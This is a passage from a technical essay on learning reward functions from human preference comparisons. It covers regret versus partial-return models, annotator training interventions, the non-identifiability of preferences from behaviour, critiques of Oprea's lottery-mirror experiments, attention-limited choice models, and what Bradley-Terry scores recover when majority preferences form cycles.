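Wu replies that it doesn't matter whether people noticed a swap without saying so, because annotation platforms record only labels, and an annotator who doesn't object leaves a corrupted label in the data. This would be true if platforms swapped labels, but they ordinarily record the original click, and a participant's failure to notice a later swap doesn't make that click wrong.

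The 21% who justified the swapped response are better evidence for Wu's view, because they found reasons for an answer they had rejected moments before. This supports the worry that people can invent the reasons they give, but a person can invent a reason for a real preference. The choices were also probably weak, which may matter. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

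Earlier studies that Wu cites come closer to showing that asking can create a preference. In one case, after people chose between faces, researchers swapped their choices, and the false choice influenced what those people chose later. Secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Perhaps these people had no firm preference and formed one around the answer they thought they had given. Or they may have treated the false answer as evidence of what they had thought earlier.

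Researchers could learn more by asking annotators to compare the same two responses again, some after a page that swapped their choice and others after an ordinary page. If annotators who saw the ordinary page repeated their choices, those choices would reflect something stable. If those who saw the swap switched to the response attributed to them, that stability would depend partly on what they believed they had chosen. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as a subject for future work.

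### Partial return and regret

People can also give different answers because they interpret the question differently. Suppose a developer shows someone two short clips of a delivery van and asks which she prefers. She could compare what the van gained in each clip, or how well each driver was heading towards the destination. She might have settled views on both and still have no single answer until she decides which comparison the developer means.

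Most reward learning from clips assumes that people compare clips by partial return, the total reward collected during a clip. For a clip $\sigma$ with rewards $r_t$, this is $R(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$. The standard model is Bradley-Terry with partial returns as the scores.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. Here regret means how far a clip falls short of the best available course, which is different from the feeling of missing out in regret theory. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that the van can expect from state $s$ onwards. If nothing in the environment is random,

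$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The model puts these numbers into the same Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better.

A van is on a straight road, four cells from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from its score and arriving adds 50, so the best total from the start is 46. A coin worth 1, which the van can collect once, lies one cell away in the opposite direction. One clip shows the van making two moves away from the destination and collecting the coin, and the other shows it making two moves towards the destination.

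| | Away, with the coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | 44 | 48 |
| Regret | 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3 | 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0 |

The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the detour 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts 5%.

The models also treat luck differently. When outcomes are random, regret adds up the shortfall of each decision:

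$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best total the van can expect after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but her regret is still positive because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Whether people compare partial returns or regret affects what a learner can find out from their answers. Suppose a person can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, or get nothing for certain. The gamble is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above nothing and nothing above losing in both cases, so her answers don't show whether she would want the gamble. A person who compares regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, and the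 safe option to both when it is 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return, the total reward within a clip, can fail to do so even when people's answers are noisy. For example, a van might receive a reward of −1 for every move until it arrives. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the van now receives 1 for every move, so it would collect the most reward by never arriving.

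The regret model also has a drawback, because it assumes that people can recognise the best course. An annotator who wrongly thinks that the road ahead is closed may prefer the detour, and a learner that assumes regret will attribute that preference to her values instead of her mistake about the road.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to play a delivery game. Coins added points, roadblocks and brick roads carried extra penalties, and hitting a sheep ended the trip with a loss of 50 points. The workers then compared short paths. The researchers knew the reward function because they had taught the workers the scoring, so they could check which model better predicted the workers' answers. The regret model predicted them better, and reward functions learned with that model led to better driving.

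### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a preference model. In three randomised experiments with the same game, some participants received an intervention designed to make them compare partial returns, others received one designed to make them compare regret, and a control group received neither.

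The first experiment displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. The second trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and corrected their answers on practice pairs. A follow-up tested trained people on a new game about a spaceship. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

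The table gives the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence towards it:

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
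| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Regret predicted the control group's answers better in every experiment, which supports the finding by Knox and colleagues. Showing people the numbers and training them both made a clear difference. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return.

In another follow-up, tunnels moved the van to random places. A question meant to make people consider the luck in each outcome instead made their answers fit the regret model better, although that model doesn't account for luck. So developers can't assume a question will have the effect they want.

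The smaller experiments need replication. Nine or ten people answered about 50 questions each, and the statistical tests treated every answer as independent evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

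### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

A defender of these interventions can compare them to explaining a form before somebody fills it in. If half the annotators think "better" means "gained more points" and the other half "drove more sensibly", a learner that assumes either meaning will misread some of them. Telling everyone which comparison to make removes the ambiguity without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express a reward function, not the function itself.

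However, a better fit between answers and model does not show that this worked. Researchers could train people to prefer whichever path contains more left turns, and a model based on left turns would then predict their answers very well. Outside the laboratory, a developer also could not calculate the correct partial return or regret to display without already knowing the reward function she was trying to learn.

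Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a better test because they knew the true scoring rule. They fitted reward functions to each group's answers and checked how well a van that maximised them would score. Answers from people trained on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's answers. The training improved measurement, because the answers carried more usable information about a scoring rule that existed before the question.

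For partial return, training raised the fit by 22 points, but the learned reward functions still performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to comparing equally long paths, which cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every move. Adding 50 artificial comparisons between paths of different lengths improved the results. So people's choices can conform closely to a preference model and still lack information needed to learn a good reward function.

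The two groups also differed in how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on regret averaged 6.3 and people trained on partial return averaged 4.2. The second group often gave answers that followed the rule but not their own view of which path was better. A learner can still use those answers if it treats them as reports about points collected so far, rather than as statements of which path people wanted the van to take.

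Outside games where annotators are taught the scoring, there is no true reward function to check their answers against. Training could then change what annotators value as well as how they report it, and a good fit to their answers would not show whether it had. One check would be to ask trained and untrained annotators later, in ordinary words, whether they like how the resulting system behaves. If training only clarified the question, the untrained group should also prefer the system that learned from trained annotators.

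For chatbots, developers usually treat each answer as a single step, where partial return and regret make the same predictions. The difference would matter if annotators compared whole conversations or long tasks. For example, they might compare an assistant that guesses at a diagnosis and happens to be right with one that asks a sensible question first and has not yet reached an answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment. An annotator can say that winning the lottery is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision, and a learner trained on only one of these judgments will miss the other.

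## Whether a departure from the model is a preference or a mistake

Someone who prefers the van's detour may like collecting coins or may be mistaken about the road ahead. A learner that doesn't already know the scoring has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour reflect what she wants and which reflect mistakes in how she tries to get it, and watching her for longer may not help.

### Why any reward fits any behaviour

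*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a learner with the unrealistic advantage of already knowing what the person would do in every situation. The paper calls this complete description of her behaviour a policy, $\pi$. The policy comes from a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

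Their first result is that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A learner that allows every possible planner can therefore conclude nothing about the reward from the policy.

Other ambiguities in learning from behaviour are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. A driver who always takes the same road might like it or might have no alternative, and watching her in another town could settle the question. More observation can't settle whether a departure is a preference or a mistake, because the ambiguity remains even when the learner has seen everything the person would do. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best course by at least half the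 largest possible shortfall.

Suppose Ana wants to catch a nine o'clock train but often misses it because she underestimates how long the walk takes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit her behaviour, or anyone else's:

- **Indifferent:** the planner ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$, and every action has a reward of 0.
- **Greedy:** the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In each situation, the reward is 1 for the action that Ana takes and 0 for every other action.
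- **Anti-greedy:** the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for the action that Ana takes and 0 for every other action.

A learner can also reverse both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$.

| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she acts | What a helper should do |
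|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To catch the train | Underestimates the walk | Tell her to leave earlier |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Anything |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid whatever she does | Always picks the worst action | Stop her |
| Reversed | To miss the train | Like someone trying to catch it who underestimates the walk | Make her later |

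All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can use any of them to work out when Ana will reach the station, but to help her we need to know which one is correct.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program can generate the policy from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions than the policy. The greedy one, for example, adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 to the actions in the policy and a search for the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore all about as simple as any explanation can be.

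This is true even if the shortest description of Ana's behaviour is that she wants to catch the train and underestimates the walk. The program for the indifferent planner can calculate what such a person would do and then label the whole calculation as habit, so it contains the sensible explanation without counting any of it as what she wants. The reversed explanation is just as hard to exclude, because it adds only two minus signs to the sensible one.

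The argument depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. The shortest programs for the same explanation in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding the highest reward add at most a small number of symbols. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, and a designer who chose one that didn't would already have decided which explanation to favour.

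They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is only a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would give no reason to choose the sensible explanation even if it were as simple as the others.

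Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. A measure that also counts running time still favours the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a learner could meet that requirement by using the indifferent explanation in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

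Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions that it can't get from observation. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be. Their proof doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are complicated or controversial. A few might be enough to exclude the absurd explanations, and the learner could then use data to choose among those that remain.

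### Assumptions that could separate wants from mistakes

Almost anyone would say that Ana misjudges the walk, not that she loves missing trains. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions about each other that go beyond favouring simple explanations. A learner that adopted these assumptions would reject all the degenerate explanations, and its conclusions would make sense to the people it was helping. But people agree less about difficult cases. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's puzzle, the participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Americans and Indians have also explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A learner would have to decide whose judgments to adopt, and whether to use those made before or after hearing the arguments.

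Economists have a method that doesn't require a complete model of the planner. They set aside choices that someone made under poor conditions and treat the rest as evidence of what she wants. This approach owes much to Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The usual reason for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. If Ana thinks a ten-minute walk takes five minutes, the time she leaves is weak evidence of how much she wants to catch the train. The time she leaves after checking a map is better evidence. The method relies on her own better-informed choices rather than on an outsider's idea of what is good for her.

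However, people can understand their options and still choose badly. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with choices between two fixed sums of money, where the larger sum was always the better choice. Before choosing, participants filled in a table of what each option would pay. They chose the larger sum 97% of the time when their table was correct and 65% of the time when it wasn't. But participants had filled in the table correctly for a quarter of the wrong choices, so excluding only choices based on a misunderstanding would have missed these mistakes.

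Asking people how confident they are might catch more mistakes, but it might also flag choices that aren't mistakes. In the same study, participants chose between safer and riskier lotteries. They chose the safer one 43% of the time when they rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, and 78% of the time otherwise. Excluding their less confident choices would therefore make people look more averse to risk. When Bernheim and colleagues asked why participants were less than fully confident about their risky choices, the most important reason in half of the cases was that they couldn't know what they would get. This suggests many were worried about the outcome rather than the quality of their decision.

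Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated the survey with a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where not knowing the outcome was the main reason, people said it made them unsure which decision was best. That is good evidence that most of them understood the confidence question. But being unsure which lottery is better doesn't show that someone picked the wrong one, and Enke and Graeber say researchers haven't settled whether aversion to small risks is a mistake.

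Another possible assumption, called resource rationality, is that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so they make mistakes mainly where avoiding them would take too much effort. This could explain why Ana guesses the length of the walk instead of timing it. It excludes the reversed explanation, because someone who wanted to miss the train could save herself the walk by staying at home, and it excludes the anti-greedy one for a similar reason. But it doesn't exclude the greedy explanation, in which Ana gets exactly what she wants with no effort, or the possibility that she wants nothing, in which case every habit is equally sensible. To exclude those, a learner would need a further assumption about which rewards are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that some biases may have been efficient only in the environments where humans evolved, and that explaining them this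 way assumes people want roughly what evolution favoured.

A learner could also estimate a person's biases along with her preferences. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this with Bayesian inference and a short list of possible biases. One was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $u$ that is $d$ hours away counts as $u/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1, and someone can have a snack worth 6 at five o'clock or a dinner worth 10 at six. At noon, the snack counts as $6/6 = 1$ and the dinner as $10/7$, or about 1.4, so she plans to wait. At five o'clock, the snack counts as 6 and the dinner as 5, so she eats the snack. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise would infer from one choice each way that she values the two about equally, while one that allows for discounting can explain both choices with the correct values.

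This works only if the person's real biases are on the list and the learner treats discounting as part of the planner. The same two choices would also fit if she really does want the snack more once it is in front of her.

Rohin Shah and colleagues avoided the list by training a flexible model of the planner. One way is to start the model as a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the person's behaviour. This relies on people being close enough to rational that the model doesn't settle on a completely different explanation. The other way is to train it first on tasks where the reward is already known. That gives the model real examples of people's mistakes, but it assumes they make the same mistakes when the reward is unknown.

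### Lotteries without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) uses tasks with a known reward to study prospect theory. People typically value a small chance of winning money at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less. For losses, they do the opposite. They also turn down an even chance of losing 10 dollars unless they could win well over 10. Economists have often treated these patterns as attitudes to risk. If they are, the patterns should disappear when there is no risk.

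In the main experiment, 184 people saw sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained 25 dollars and 10 were empty. As a lottery, the set paid the contents of one box that a computer picked at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. Participants valued each set by choosing between it and fixed sums that rose in steps of one dollar. Each person completed twelve lottery tasks and the twelve matching mirror tasks, and either kind was equally likely to come first. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value this mirror at 22.50 dollars, so identifying mistakes requires no other assumption about preferences.

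Participants made the same errors with mirrors that prospect theory describes with lotteries. They overvalued sets with money in 10 or 25 of the boxes and undervalued sets with money in 75 or 90. The pattern for gains and losses was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in one task also tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

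Oprea concludes that these patterns come largely from the difficulty of valuing lotteries, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as evidence of what people want. In another version of the experiment, changing how participants reported their valuations affected those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. We wouldn't expect this if people were reporting stable attitudes to risk.

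### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Mirrors are unusual, and many participants found them confusing. On the blog Data Colada, the psychologist Uri Simonsohn summarises a critique he wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. It reports that three-quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median valuation of each mirror was about equal to its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants valued a better prospect below a worse one, such as a 90% chance of 25 dollars below a 10% chance of the same amount. In earlier experiments, about 3% did so.

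Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose 80% of people correctly value the mirror with money in 10 boxes at 2.50 dollars, and the other 20% pick a number at random between 0 and 25. The average answer rises to 4.50 dollars. With money in 90 boxes, the same carelessness lowers the average from 22.50 to 20.50 dollars. People then appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although nobody has weighed any chances. The median stays correct in both cases.

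In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the patterns remain among people who made no comprehension errors if we look at averages instead of medians. About three-quarters of the mirror errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and they were still strongly correlated with lottery errors. He also argues that the comprehension questions were there to train people, who could guess freely and received corrections. Mistakes about mirrors fell by more than half during the questions, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as though a mirror were a lottery.

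This is a good reply to the claim that most participants never understood the payment rule. It is less convincing about careless answers, because those would also shift the averages. Someone who picked at random from 0 to 25 dollars would err in the direction of prospect theory between 75% and 90% of the time on these sets of boxes. Someone careless throughout would also show the pattern in both mirrors and lotteries, which could produce the correlation. Oprea includes low effort in what he means by a response to complexity. So the disagreement is partly about whether participants in earlier experiments were as careless as his, and the figures of 21% and 3% suggest that they weren't.

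Simple choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split. In such an experiment, George Wu found that people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but there was no such difference for mirrors. Ferdinand Vieider, however, reports nearly identical choices for lotteries and mirrors.

The study by Bernheim and colleagues suggests why results might differ. Its 999 participants chose between bags of coloured tickets. In the risky tasks, tickets in the same bag could pay different sums. In the riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same sum, which participants sometimes had to calculate from a formula such as 0.8 × 30 dollars. When participants chose without first filling in a table of payments, the results resembled Oprea's. They chose the safe sum over a gamble 76% of the time, and the plainly stated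 sum over the one they had to calculate 64% of the time. The common-ratio effect also appeared in both kinds of task, at 17 percentage points in the risky ones and 14 in the riskless ones.

When participants filled in the table first, wrong choices in the riskless tasks fell from 24% to 11% and the patterns there became much weaker, but the patterns in the risky tasks were as strong as before. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that many people had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. If so, their riskless answers reflected their attitudes to risk and don't show that their choices between real gambles were mistakes. The researchers also found some support for two other explanations. People may have distrusted their own arithmetic, or may have used their attitude to risk as a shortcut to avoid a calculation.

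Matching patterns are therefore weak evidence that two kinds of choice share the same mistake. The results with the table make it hard to dismiss risk aversion as confusion about the options. But they don't show that people would endorse it on reflection, since in a much easier task a quarter of the wrong choices came with correct tables.

### Attention and default answers

Annotators may also overlook something that would have changed their choice. If they split almost evenly between two chatbot answers, the answers may be about equally good. Alternatively, one may contain a serious error that few annotators noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both possibilities with the formula

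$$\log \frac{P(x \text{ over } y)}{P(y \text{ over } x)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is what the difference in reward between the two answers would be if annotators considered everything relevant. Attention, $\beta$, is zero or positive and determines how much that difference affects their choices. The default, $\eta$, is a tendency to pick one answer regardless of the difference, perhaps because it comes first or looks more polished. Bradley-Terry assumes $\eta$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1 for every pair.

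The formula is based on rational inattention, a form of resource rationality. An annotator weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort of getting the information she needs. If a unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, her best strategy gives $\beta = 1/\kappa$, and her default depends on how often she would pick each answer before examining this pair. This resembles the effort-saving justification for the Boltzmann rule, except that $\kappa$ can differ from pair to pair. Xing uses the formula as an approximation, because the derivation covers choices given a particular set of facts, not overall choice shares.

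With no default, low attention has the same effect as a larger noise scale, because choices reveal only the product of attention and the reward gap. Enough choices will still reliably identify the better answer, but if attention falls to a tenth, it takes about 100 times as many. If attention is zero, no number of choices gives any information about the reward.

A learner can mistake defaults for reward, as it can with habits, without the model fitting any worse. Suppose answer A's true reward is 1 higher than answer B's, but annotators favour longer answers, and B's length adds 1.5 to its log-odds of being chosen over A. If each answer gets a fixed bonus that depends on its length, Bradley-Terry can fit the choices perfectly, but it will score B 0.5 above A.

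Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when there are no defaults and most annotators choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and C's score fixed at 0, Bradley-Terry gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11. B ranks first because it beats C so clearly, even though A is better and usually beats B. More data would increase the learner's confidence in this wrong ranking, not correct it.

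Using a more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B, which gives log-odds of 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward gap in A's favour | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are close | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A's advantage is hard to see | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better, but A looks better | −2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Xing proves that this is always possible. For any rewards $v$ and any attention levels, setting the default for each pair to

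$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$$

reproduces the observed log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ exactly. If attention is zero, the default accounts for everything, as Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner does. Rational inattention tells us a lot about how people choose, but once defaults can take any value, a learner still can't work out what they want.

### What would separate the explanations

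If developers could assume that there are no defaults, each majority would show which answer was better, though not by how much. If they could also assume that every pair gets equal attention, the log-odds would give the relative sizes of the gaps between answers. They can partly test this second assumption, because if both assumptions hold, the log-odds will fit a single scale, with no cyclic part.

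Xing ran a test of this kind on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single scale was correct. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and it became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different people and prompts. Passing the test wouldn't rule out consistent defaults such as the bonus for length.

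Developers could measure some defaults directly. If annotators favour whichever answer comes first, swapping the order reverses that effect but leaves the reward gap unchanged, so averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the effect. Averaging wouldn't remove a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer is the same in both orders. To measure that preference, developers could ask annotators to compare short and long versions of the same content.

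They could also increase attention, for example by giving annotators more time or having an expert list the facts to check. If this doubled attention without changing the default, A's share would rise from 60% to 69% under the first two explanations in the table and fall to 45% under the third. The experiment would show which answer was better, but it couldn't distinguish a small gap that annotators saw clearly from a large one that they mostly missed.

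Response times might help distinguish preferences from mistakes. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Single choices contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as making it one step closer to the target. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it. Response times could also mislead a developer about hidden errors, because an annotator who never notices that an answer is wrong may choose it quickly.

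All these methods still need normative assumptions. Giving annotators more time helps only if we count their more careful choices as better evidence of what they want. An expert's list of things to check might change what annotators care about as well as what they notice.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help identify her preferences when her actions fit more than one explanation. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. A record of her reasoning would show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. A researcher looking for this reasoning in her brain would first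 have to know which signals represented the cards, Bob and the chance of winning.

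## What a reward learner recovers when its assumed structure is wrong

Developers who train reward models rarely know how annotators reached their decisions. They have a list of comparisons between answers, and they usually fit one score per answer to it. Training produces scores whether or not the annotators' preferences lie on a scale, and developers can't tell which is the case by looking at the scores. How the scores should be interpreted depends on how well a scale fits the preferences.

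### The closest fit to the comparisons

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data alone. Each record contains a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. For a given prompt, let $w_{ij}$ be how often answer $i$ beats answer $j$. The share of their comparisons that $i$ wins is then

$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}.$$

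They call these shares the conditional preference distribution. A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all of them if and only if each answer has a positive number $h$ such that

$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ji}} = \frac{h_i}{h_j}$$

for every pair that annotators compared. The score of answer $i$ is then $\log h_i$.

Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, so the odds of each choice are 7/3. If these odds were ratios of the options' scores, their product would be $\frac{h_A}{h_B}\cdot\frac{h_B}{h_C}\cdot\frac{h_C}{h_A} = 1$. But 7/3 cubed is about 12.7, so no set of scores fits.

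Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model in a specific sense. It minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\, D\big(p_{ij} \,\big\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between the two answers, $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how far the predicted share $q$ is from the real share $p$. If the ratio condition holds, every term can be zero, and with enough data the learner recovers the real shares however unevenly the developer collected them. If it fails, the learner has to get some pairs wrong, and errors on rarely compared pairs cost it least.

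In the cycle, all three answers get the same score if each pair is compared equally often. Suppose instead that A and B are compared 200 times and each other pair 100 times. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. C wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so its score is midway between the other two. A wins 140 times against B and 30 times against C, for a total of 170. If A's score is $d$ above C's and B's is $d$ below, then $200\,\sigma(2d) + 100\,\sigma(d) = 170$, which gives $d \approx 0.16$.

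| Comparisons | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| Twice as many of A and B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | A, C, B |
| Twice as many of B and C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | B, A, C |
| Twice as many of C and A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | C, B, A |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, so the differences between the rankings come entirely from data collection. In the second row, A ranks above C although 70% of annotators prefer C, and C ranks above B although 70% prefer B. Any ranking of these answers must contradict at least one majority, but this one contradicts two. More data in the same proportions would only increase the learner's confidence in this ranking.

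Training can turn a gap of 0.16, which predicts that annotators choose A over C 54% of the time, into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\pi_0$. As Raheja and Pochhi set out, the best policy for that objective gives answer $i$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(i)\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the original model gives each answer equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 80% of the time, C 16% and B 3%. With twice as many comparisons of C and A, the trained model would give C 80% of the time.

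Developers sometimes make their data uneven on purpose. The method in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) repeatedly searches for new examples similar to those its reward model predicts wrongly or with low confidence. This is a sensible way to correct errors if preferences fit a single scale. But if the model is wrong because preferences form a cycle, the extra examples change how much each pair counts in training and may only move the error to another pair.

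A perfect fit to the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show that people judge answers on a single scale. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits when, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two fixed distributions. A developer can arrange this without asking anyone to compare answers, by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the strong model's probability of giving it divided by the weak model's. If the strong model gives answer A 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, A's score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

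### How consistent people produce a group cycle

The three rates of 70% add up to 2.1, and the triangle inequality allows at most 2. Annotators who each keep a fixed ranking and make no errors can't quite produce these rates, but they can produce a cycle with rates of two-thirds, as the second traveller's rankings did. For example, three annotators who rank answers by accuracy, brevity and warmth respectively might give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Doubling the number of comparisons between A and B again puts A first and B last, with scores of 0.13 and −0.13.

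Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often majority preferences form a cycle, with most annotators preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They require only that a reward model give the higher score to the answer most annotators prefer in each pair. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide annotators among the six rankings produce a cycle.

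The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of answers. Suppose three annotators each pick a ranking uniformly at random (an assumption called impartial culture). For any three answers, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings form a cycle, or about 5.6%. Thirty answers contain ten separate groups of three, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one is at least about 44%. With 300 answers it is above 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators and $n$ answers, the chance is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

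They extend this to a Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top, picking each next answer with probability proportional to its weight $\lambda$. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

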